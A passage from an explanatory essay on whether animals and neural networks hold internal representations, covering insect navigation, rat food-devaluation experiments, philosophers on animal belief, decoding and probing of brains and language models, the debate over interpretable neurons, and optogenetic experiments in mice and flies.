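Other recent work also explains or achieves navigation without a map. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (November 2025) describes bees that had to start their journey in a tunnel angled 45 degrees to one side. They corrected their course when they came out, and path integration alone can explain this. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (May 2026) describes a flying robot that makes a short practice flight near home, during which it trains a small neural network to turn a camera image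 directly into a home vector. The network contains no map of the area. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* (Bollig, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that desert ants can use hostile encounters with other ants as a guide to where they are.

The evidence is mixed. *The internal maps of insects* finds that models are converging on a small set of mechanisms that account for a wide range of insect behaviour without stored knowledge of how places relate to one another, but that these mechanisms do not fully explain some results. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) showed that walking bumblebees can store several vectors at once and recall them at a familiar place, which a map built from vectors would require.

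In a better test, researchers could first work out what a bee can see across the whole area, including the ground. They could then choose release sites where the best-matching view would lead a bee away from the hive, and shift the bees' clocks with artificial daylight instead of an anaesthetic. Bees with a map should fly home from these sites, while bees steering by views should fly the wrong way, in a direction the researchers had predicted.

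Dhein (2023) argues in *The cognitive map debate in insects* that the dispute has lasted because the two groups have different aims and theoretical commitments. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Menzel and Wehner trained at the same time under the same mentor, and both at first rejected the idea that honeybees have maps. Menzel was later drawn to American research on learning, while Wehner stayed with a European tradition that emphasised instinct.

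### Morgan's canon

Cheung and colleagues say that proof of a map requires "results that cannot be explained by other known mechanisms". In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a similar rule, known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Morgan wanted to restrain people who read human reasoning into anecdotes about clever pets.

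The usual objection to Morgan's canon is that it prefers one explanation without any evidence that it is true. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued that when the data fit both a simple and a complex process, we should withhold judgement. It is also unclear what counts as simple. An insect that steers by remembered views may need to store many of them, while one with a map could keep a single record and use it for many journeys. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude higher processes when there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

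The objection seems right about the bees. The 2014 experiment does not show that bees have a map, but they may still have one despite the success of the rival explanation. Cheung and colleagues need to establish only that the experiment does not show a map, since they were replying to a paper with "proves" in its title.

### Rats and devalued food

Inferring a belief from behaviour is hard because beliefs and desires produce behaviour together. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat pressing a lever might want food and believe that pressing brings it, or it might press out of habit, with no belief about the result.

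Experimenters get round this by changing the value of the food without involving the lever. First, a rat learns to press the lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, it eats the same pellets and an injection makes it ill. Finally, it returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If it presses less than rats that did not learn to associate the pellets with illness, it cannot have learned to do so from the results of pressing, because nothing unpleasant has ever followed a press.

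One way to describe the difference is by what the rat stores. A rat guided by the expected result works out

value of pressing = P(food | press) × value of food

If half of all lever presses bring food and the food is worth 10, a press is worth 5 on average. If illness lowers the food's value to −4, the value of a press falls at once to −2. A rat with a habit has stored only the 5, and will keep pressing until pressing has led to bad outcomes. Shea (2008) treats an immediate drop as the signature of goal-directed decisions.

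In experiments that Christopher Adams reported in 1982, rats showed the drop after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, perhaps because long practice had turned the action into a habit. The drop might also occur because the illness made everything connected with the cage less attractive. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested this in 1985 by training rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then devaluing one of the foods. The rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned that food. Another test, which the review by Blaisdell (2008) discusses alongside devaluation, changes the effect of pressing instead of the value of the food. The experimenter gives so much free food that pressing no longer makes food more likely, and sees whether the rat stops.

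In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed using experiments like these to decide whether an animal's action comes from a belief and a desire. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can settle the question and that the tests neglect animals' evolution and natural surroundings. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defends the proposal against these objections.

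Their best example is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal comes before food, and pecks at the signal. The experimenter then changes the rules so that a peck cancels the food. The pecking dies away, so food follows the signal again, and the pecking comes back. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, the food made it start pecking again.

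A failed test can also mislead experimenters. Heyes and Dickinson report that thirsty rats work harder for sugar solution than for dry pellets, but only if they have previously had both foods while thirsty. Butterfill notes in *Preference vs Aversion* that illness can produce an aversion to a food without stopping the animal from pressing for it. The rat may have to taste the food again before its new dislike affects what it does. An experimenter who left out either experience would wrongly conclude that the rat had no relevant desire.

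The results are strong evidence that a rat stores the link between lever and food separately from the value of the food. Calling the first a belief and the second a desire is a further step, since a short computer program could also store the two separately. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, would take this step in a limited way, arguing that animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to a particular context, without the general conceptual abilities that let people use what they know in any context.

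Heyes and Dickinson apply the same standard to maps. They ask how we could know that a bee's "cognitive map" has content for the bee, rather than just for the person studying it, unless it can guide behaviour that is rational in light of that content. Evolution can make unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's normal surroundings, so they think the test has to use abnormal ones. Bees with shifted clocks are in abnormal surroundings, but getting home would meet their standard only if something like a belief about the hive's location had guided the flight.

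### What does the dog believe?

Some philosophers doubt that we could ever say what such a belief was. Donald Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat and then barks up an oak, though the cat is in a different tree. We say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. For a person, the answer would depend on many other beliefs about trees and age, but nothing in the dog's behaviour seems to reveal whether it has such beliefs. Davidson also argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language.

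In 1979, Stich raised a related problem about a dog that has buried a bone. The dog knows little of what we know about bones, so our word "bone" does not express its concept, and neither does any other word we might try. Stich thought this made it hard to decide whether the dog has a belief, because its state works much like one but we cannot say what the belief is.

Jacob Beck replied in 2013 that a mental state can have real content that is hard to put into words if its format differs from that of a sentence. Animals' sense of quantity is an example. Many animals can tell 10 items from 20 about as easily as 40 from 80, but have trouble telling 40 from 45, because their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers. An animal's representation of 40 items is therefore less precise than "there are 40" but more precise than "there are many".

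Beck's point answers the argument from translation, but it does not settle which content a state has. In the ants' case, unlike the dog's, we have two good sentences, one about metres and one about strides, and the difficulty is choosing between them. Allen (1995) thinks it is a mistake to insist on defining content before doing experiments, and would refine the notion by comparing species. That may well lead to better experiments, but the results of the existing experiment on stilts fit both sentences.

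In a 1983 article on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, Dennett applied his intentional stance to fieldwork and recommended attributing beliefs and desires to animals as a way to generate tests. He was less concerned with finding the one correct sentence to describe an animal's belief. A vervet monkey that gives the leopard call may just be frightened, may want the others to run into the trees, or may want them to believe that there is a leopard. Each hypothesis suggests something to look for. A monkey that calls only out of fear should also call when alone, but Dennett mentioned reports that lone males who met a leopard climbed a tree in silence.

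In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) examined Dennett's argument alongside that of the zoologist Donald Griffin, who also wanted researchers to use more intentional language. Heyes and Dickinson later raised a worry that applies to both arguments. People readily see purposes even in sunflowers that turn to the sun, and researchers lack a way to rule such descriptions out. Dennett's method helps when the hypotheses make different predictions. But a monkey would also stay silent when alone if its alarm response simply depended on seeing companions, and researchers would have to test that too.

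### Which internal state?

Even the clearest of these experiments does not show which internal state carries the information. An ant on stilts would overshoot whether it counted strides using signals from sense organs in its legs or by adding up the commands that its nervous system sends to its legs.

Wystrach and colleagues say that ants probably store views in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain, and the goal direction in another region, the central complex. They base this on earlier research and a computer model, since their own experiments measured only how the ants turned and walked. It is also unclear what the stored views contain. *Lateralised memory networks may explain the use of higher-order visual features* (Filippi, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of scene representation that ants use as still largely unknown.

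The rats' behaviour is also compatible with more than one way of storing what they learned. A rat could keep the value of the food in one group of cells and the link between lever and food in another, or it could spread both across the same cells, as the monkeys in Burnston's example did with motion and colour. In either case, it would stop pressing the lever for food that had made it ill.

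## Decoding: reading information from brains and networks

Decoding starts with recordings of internal states, which behavioural experiments don't measure directly. Researchers train a simple statistical model to use these recordings to predict something about the world, such as where a rat is or what a person is looking at. If the predictions are better than chance on new recordings, the states carry information about what the model predicts. Machine-learning researchers call this model a probe.

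### How a linear decoder works

Suppose an experimenter records two cells while a rat is at the left or right end of a track, and counts how many times each cell fires in a second:

| Rat's position | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 2 |
| Left | 10 | 6 |
| Right | 2 | 6 |
| Right | 6 | 10 |

Neither cell is enough alone, because each sometimes fires six times at both ends. A linear decoder multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results:

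score = w_A × A + w_B × B + c

A positive score means "left" and a negative score means "right". One simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activity on the right, (4, 8), from the average on the left, (8, 4), which gives 4 and −4. Setting c to 0 then puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, and the decoder's answer depends only on which cell fired more.

Next, the experimenter tests the decoder on trials that were not used to choose the weights. Suppose the counts are (7, 5) and (4, 5) on the left, and (5, 6) and (3, 8) on the right. The scores are 8, −4, −4 and −20, so the decoder gets three out of four right, where guessing would get two on average. New trials are essential because a decoder with many cells and few training trials can fit almost anything. With 100 cells and 50 trials, some set of weights will normally sort the training trials perfectly even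 if the experimenter labelled them by tossing a coin.

The same calculation works on any list of numbers. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes its use on magnetic recordings from a person's head, typically with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies it to each layer of a language model, with an 80/20 split, to decode, for example, which arithmetic operation the model is performing at each step of a problem. To decode a quantity instead of a category, researchers use the score itself as the estimate.

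### What decoders have found

In 1993, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded between 73 and 148 cells at once in the rat hippocampus, the region that contains place cells, and accurately predicted the rats' movements from the cells' joint firing. When a rat is resting, similar decoders sometimes return a series of places where the rat is not. Researchers use this method to identify the firing sequences that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski cite as evidence of an inner map. But they can't determine from the decoder's output whether the rat is planning a route, remembering one or doing neither.

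Brain scanners measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many cells. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes an influential 2001 study by Haxby and colleagues. Earlier researchers had averaged the activity of whole regions and concluded that the fusiform face area specialised in faces. Haxby and colleagues instead analysed the pattern of activity across voxels. Even when they excluded that area from the analysis, they could still tell when people were looking at faces.

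Probes have recovered many properties from language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) decodes words' parts of speech from BERT, and the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160m. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) decodes people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, using the 4,096 activations that the eighth layer produces at the end of a person's name.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

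Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without matching their parts. A researcher shows both systems the same pictures and measures, within each system, how different the internal states are for every pair of pictures. The score is the correlation between the two sets of differences. Here is an invented example with four pictures:

| Pair | Difference in a brain area | Difference in a network layer | Is only one of them an animal? |
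|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog, hammer | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Dog, chair | 0.8 | 15 | 1 |
| Cat, hammer | 0.7 | 11 | 1 |
| Cat, chair | 1.0 | 17 | 1 |
| Hammer, chair | 0.3 | 5 | 0 |

The correlation between the brain area and the network layer is 0.99, although one set of numbers comes from voxels and the other from activations. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the method to compare recordings from individual cells in monkeys with brain scans of people who had seen the same 92 pictures, and found similar groupings in both species.

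A high score means that two systems tend to treat the same pairs as alike, though they may do so for different reasons. The last column of the table records only the answer to one yes-or-no question, yet it correlates at 0.95 with the brain area. If the animals in the pictures were also rounder than the tools and furniture, a system that registered only roundness could score just as well. The method also reveals little about vehicles, because rotating all of a layer's activations together changes the role of each individual activation but preserves every distance. These limits matter because claims that different networks converge on the same representations often rest on such scores.

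### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists take successful decoding as strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. The brain represents things in patterns of activity across many cells.
2. If the brain uses such a pattern, other cells must be able to read it.
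3. A cell that receives the pattern does something like adding up weighted inputs.
4. A linear decoder also adds up weighted inputs, so what it can read, the brain can probably read too.

Researchers who accept this argument avoid more powerful, non-linear decoders, which might extract information that no cell could. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders, too, will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

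Their best evidence comes from regions that neuroscientists understand well. Most cells in a visual region called MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from scans correctly 86% of the time using the primary visual cortex and 65% of the time using MT. A bias in how the early visual areas respond to different directions seems to explain this. Low accuracy can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain brain regions in macaques, although recordings from single cells show that those regions strongly distinguish one face from another.

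*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* describes the problem in terms of two receivers, the experimenter and the cortex. Information that the experimenter can read is only potential information for the cortex.

The objection is weaker for artificial networks, because a probe can read exactly the numbers that the next layer receives, whereas a voxel is a scanner's summary that no neuron receives. But the next layer applies its own weights to those numbers, so it may not use the combination that the probe found.

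### Does behaviour follow the decoder?

One way to test whether the brain uses information is to check whether behaviour varies with it. In a 2007 study by Williams and colleagues, people judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. Shape category could be decoded from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later stage of visual processing. In the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the early areas, decoding worked on trials people got right and failed on trials they got wrong.

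Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used a finer test. A decoder draws a boundary between two categories, and some pictures fall closer to it than others. If the brain relies on a similar boundary, people should take longer to categorise pictures that fall close to it. The researchers trained a decoder at every location in the scans, using a small cluster of neighbouring voxels each time. They then checked whether a picture's distance from the boundary predicted how quickly people had sorted it. The first of their two experiments used 92 pictures and 15 people in the scanner:

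| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate objects, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |

For animate objects, the link with speed was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. This suggests that much of the information elsewhere plays no direct part in the decision, but the zeros show that the test also misses information that does. No voxel passed for telling humans from animals, yet people can tell them apart, so something in their brains must support the judgement. The people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task, and the sorting times came from other people online, which would have weakened any link. Grootswagers and colleagues add that passing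 the test does not imply a causal link with behaviour.

Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024) later found links with behaviour in many more places. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, they divided the cortex into 200 regions, trained separate decoders for each of 50 people, and decoded reaction time and confidence on individual trials from regions across the whole cortex. Averaging over people may therefore hide much of the activity that goes with behaviour. But activity could also vary with reaction time because a person was tired or trying harder, so this result doesn't show that all of those regions help to make the decision.

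Ritchie and colleagues think that even a good match with behaviour would not show that the brain uses the decoded information. The primary visual cortex may carry information that correlates with what later regions use, but in a form that none of them can use.

### Unused information in language models

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two papers from 2021 that raised the same problem for language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Elazar and colleagues used probes to find the directions in a model's activations that carried a property, removed them, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for those predictions.

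A probe can also succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains the standard check, a control task in which researchers give every word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does nearly as well as the one for nouns and verbs, the first result is weak evidence that the network's activations are organised by part of speech.

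Later work has found that a probe's success or failure doesn't reliably show whether a state affects a network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a separate list of activations for each patch, plus one more list that produces the answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches, but replacing their activations had little effect because the answer was already settled. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of patches that contained objects did change the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

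Models also differ from one another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a broader category, such as the country a city belongs to, can be read from directions in a model's activations, and whether those directions control the words it predicts. Decoding worked to some degree in all four models. In Qwen3 14B, it often worked reasonably well even though the directions only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

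When a probe finds a direction that doesn't affect a network's output, the probe is sometimes at fault. *Pretty Linear Liars* uses birth years because earlier research had already found a direction that affects what Llama-2-7B writes about them, so a probe that finds a direction with no such effect has missed one that does. The paper concludes that "unregularized" probes, those with no penalty on large weights, favour features that have no such effect. In a hypothetical example, one activation varies between −10 and 10 with a person's birth year and drives the output, while another varies between −0.1 and 0.1 and drives nothing. A probe can use the second just as well as the first by giving it a weight 100 times larger, and only a penalty on large weights discourages this.

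It is also tempting to conclude that a network has lost information when a probe does better than the network's own answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for example, reports that language models can encode which of two things causes the other while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why such a gap is hard to interpret. A language model gives every possible answer a score before choosing one. Suppose that "yes" always scores 5, and "no" scores 4 when it is correct and 1 when it is not. The model always answers "yes", but anyone who could see both scores would know the right answer every time. In general,

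H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where Z is the correct answer, R is the last internal state, S is the set of scores, Ẑ is the answer given, and H is the uncertainty that remains about Z. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, H(Z | S) is 0 in this example and H(Z | Ẑ) is one bit. To show that information disappears before the scores, researchers would have to compare a decoder trained on R with one trained on S.

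### A dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false positive once in a thousand times, running it on 10,000 voxels will give about ten false positives.

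Méloux and colleagues argue that research on artificial networks produces false positives like those in the dead salmon study. They gave BERT random weights instead of trained ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. They cite similar findings for other methods, including sparse autoencoders, which can find seemingly meaningful features in an untrained network.

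Correcting for the number of tests removes chance correlations, but a probe can still decode information from an untrained network. The network turns different words into different numbers, so the probe can learn that the numbers for "wonderful" go with good reviews. This information is present in the network, but it came from the text rather than from training.

Their remedy is to compare the trained network with many random versions of the same design. The researcher trains a probe on each and calculates

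p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three results:

| Property decoded | Model | Compared with 100 random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks |
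| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | The final layers were clearly better |

In the last case, they randomised only the layers and kept the trained list of numbers that stands for each word. A probe on those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. So the model's layers add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. For film reviews, the probes gave no good evidence that training had put information about them into BERT, though BERT may still contain it.

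Neuroscientists have no equivalent of this test, since they can't give a rat the same brain with random connections. They can shuffle the labels on their trials, but that checks only whether the decoding succeeded by chance.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison a low bar. Their deeper concern is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same measurements equally well, and they want researchers to report all of those explanations instead of picking one. They take the pragmatic view that the right kind of explanation depends on what someone wants to know, but they hold that once the question is fixed, the best answer is an objective matter. They also point out that realists have just as much reason to care about this problem, because finding the one true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

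### Neurons, directions or learned features?

Every decoding study starts from some set of numbers, and it is not obvious which numbers are the network's own units. The simplest choice is the individual neuron, which in a language model usually means one number in the middle of a layer. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

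Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Two neurons, for instance, can hold three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart:

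d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

When only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0), and measuring them along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. If later layers ignore negative values, they recover the first concept perfectly. When the first two concepts are both present, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so each appears at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that vary with context.

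Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by finding directions that each stand for one thing. But Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these features are not a unique way to divide up a network's activity. Separately trained autoencoders can find different individual features, though the broader regions of activation space they cover are more stable. For example, an autoencoder with room for only a few features might describe a red circle as "red" plus "circle", while one with more room might add a single feature for red circles so that it uses fewer features at once. Both rebuild the activations, and neither description is obviously the one the network uses. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) adds that these features do not consistently beat simple linear methods at decoding.

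In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single direction that has four different effects on a language model's output, depending on how strongly it is added. This makes it difficult to give each direction one meaning.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata reconsiders evidence found with Chris Olah in 2019. In the image network InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of them were after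 ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with a simple pattern and extended to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

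In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer more systematic evidence. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one in which a given neuron would fire or random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

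*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the first measurement on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron in a large model were easy to label, explaining how the model predicts one token could involve hundreds of thousands of them. These results do not contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

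In another pseudonymous reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. A description that works on ordinary prose may fail on gibberish or on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and people most need to predict what a model will do in those cases.

Other researchers partly agree with Cammarata. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much interference. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though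 most of those neurons had something to do with the fact. However, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than probes trained on labelled examples.

If Cammarata is right, the network's design already determines what the vehicles are, so researchers have less freedom in choosing them than pragmatists about vehicles suppose. The choice of content would remain open. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of what makes this neuron fire does not mention John. Someone who sided with Neander about the frog would label the neuron by what makes it fire, which looks like a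 mixture of unrelated things, while someone who sided with Millikan would label it by what its activity is used for and say that it has one job.

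## Interventions in animal brains

A decoder may read information that the brain never uses. To find out whether an animal uses an internal state, experimenters can set that state from outside and watch what the animal does, as in the imagined test of the frog's fibre. They switch cells on with electric current or light, and off with drugs, light or surgery.

### Motion-sensitive cells in monkeys

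In MT, the motion-sensitive region of the visual cortex, cells that prefer the same direction of motion sit close together, so a weak current from an electrode excites a cluster with a shared preference. *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) used this to test whether such cells affect what a monkey reports. Monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction of the shared motion with an eye movement. They chose the cluster's preferred direction more often when the experimenters passed current through the electrode.

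One way to measure such an effect is to ask how much real motion would have done the same. Let C be the percentage of dots moving in the cluster's preferred direction, counted as negative if they move the opposite way. Let E be 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. If p is the chance that the monkey reports the preferred direction, a standard model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = bC + sE

With the invented values b = 0.1 and s = 1, the current has the same effect as adding s/b, or 10 percentage points, of real motion. With no shared motion on the screen, it raises p from 50% to 73%. With 10% of the dots moving the opposite way, it raises p from 27% to 50%.

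The experimenters decided when the current flowed, so a common cause can't explain the link between the current and the monkey's answer, as falling air pressure explains the link between a barometer reading and a storm. Chemical damage to MT also makes monkeys worse at this kind of task, so adding activity and removing it both affect the answer. What the firing represents remains open, because the monkey would look up whether the firing meant "the dots are moving up" or "look up".

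### Place cells in mice

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, chose individual cells by what the cells responded to, whereas Salzman's electrode excited whatever cells lay near its tip. They used viruses to give cells in the mouse hippocampus two extra proteins, one that glows when the cell is active and one that makes the cell fire in response to light. They could then record hundreds of cells with a microscope, through a small window above the hippocampus, while activating selected ones with a laser.

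Each mouse ran on a wheel, with its head fixed, to move along a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, it had to wait for three seconds in a reward zone, between 160 and 179 centimetres along the track, and lick at least three times there. A trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the back wall. Trained mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

Each session began with 15 minutes of ordinary running, during which the researchers recorded about 600 cells and identified about 140 as place cells. They then chose one group to stimulate: place cells for the reward zone, place cells for a start zone between 21 and 49 centimetres, or cells with no preferred place. Every time the mouse reached 105 centimetres, roughly midway between the two zones, the laser activated the chosen group for one second.

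| Cells stimulated | Sessions | Licking around the stimulation point | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12, in 8 mice | Increased | Decreased |
| Place cells for the start zone | 9, in 7 mice | No increase | Increased |
| Cells with no preferred place | 10, in 6 mice | No increase | No significant change |
| None | 12 | No increase | No significant change |

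When the laser activated reward-zone place cells, the mice licked more at a point half a metre before the reward zone. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Robinson and colleagues tested both reward-zone and start-zone cells in seven mice and compared the changes in licking. They report a p-value of 0.016, the smallest their test can give for seven animals (2/2⁷). The test gives that value only if all seven differ in the same direction, so licking must have risen more with reward-zone cells than with start-zone cells in every mouse.

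The start-zone result is in some ways more interesting, because its effect appeared after the laser had switched off. Suppose the stimulation had convinced the mouse that it was back in the middle of the start zone, at 35 centimetres, when it was really at 105. The middle of the reward zone is at 169 centimetres, so the mouse would have expected to reach it at

105 + (169 − 35) = 239 cm

That is beyond the end of the track, but the mice did run past the reward zone more often than in sessions with reward-zone stimulation. On other trials they stopped in the right place but failed to lick in time. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice, on some trials, were keeping a running total of their movements, that the stimulation set this total back, and that the pictures along the track then only partly corrected it.

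The laser probably also activated some cells above and below the layer visible through the microscope. This is a flaw by Woodward's conditions, because those cells could have caused licking without acting through the targeted ones. The researchers also estimate that one or two of the activated cells in a typical reward-zone session may have signalled reward rather than place.

A third complication is that stimulating place cells suppressed other place cells, including some that would normally have been active near the stimulation point. The mice may have licked early partly because they had lost track of where they were. The sessions with non-place cells are a poor control for this, because they caused no extra suppression even though more cells responded. The start-zone sessions are a better control, because they did cause extra suppression but licking did not increase. General confusion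 therefore can't explain the licking. If the targeted cells caused the suppression, it doesn't violate Woodward's conditions, because it is part of how those cells affect behaviour. Robinson and colleagues checked that the light-sensitive protein was largely absent from inhibitory cells, which the laser might otherwise have activated directly.

### False memories and a fly's compass

Earlier experiments on the hippocampus selected cells by their past activity. In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled cells that were active while a mouse received electric shocks in a box. They later put the mouse in a different box and activated those cells with light, and the mouse froze, as frightened mice do. This supported the idea that the cells belong to an engram, the physical trace of a memory. But activating cells that trigger freezing without any memory would have produced the same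 result.

A 2013 experiment by Ramirez, Liu and colleagues largely rules that out. They labelled cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box, then activated those cells with light while the mouse received shocks in a second box. When the mouse returned to the first box, it froze more than control mice did. The experimenters used no light in this final test, so the sight and smell of the first box must have revived something that the artificial activity had linked to the shocks. The method worked with cells in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, but not with cells in CA1, where Robinson's group later stimulated place cells.

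Robinson and colleagues point out that the cells in the fear studies mostly respond to a whole setting rather than a position within it. They also describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated a reward pathway whenever a particular place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animal was more likely to visit that cell's place. This is some evidence that a place cell keeps its connection with a place when the animal is not there, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's inner map requires. However, the stimulation would also have reinforced any other brain activity that accompanied the cell's firing.

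In the fruit fly, experimenters can shift a brain signal that represents a whole range of headings. A ring of cells at the centre of the fly's brain contains a single patch of activity, which moves round the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a new patch elsewhere on the ring, and the original disappeared. Two years later, Jonathan Green and colleagues shifted the patch chemically while flies were walking on a straight course. The flies turned in the direction that would return the patch to its earlier position. A simple "turn left" signal would not explain this, because the turn depended on where the patch had been. Like the ants on the ball, the flies seem to compare their current heading with a stored goal.

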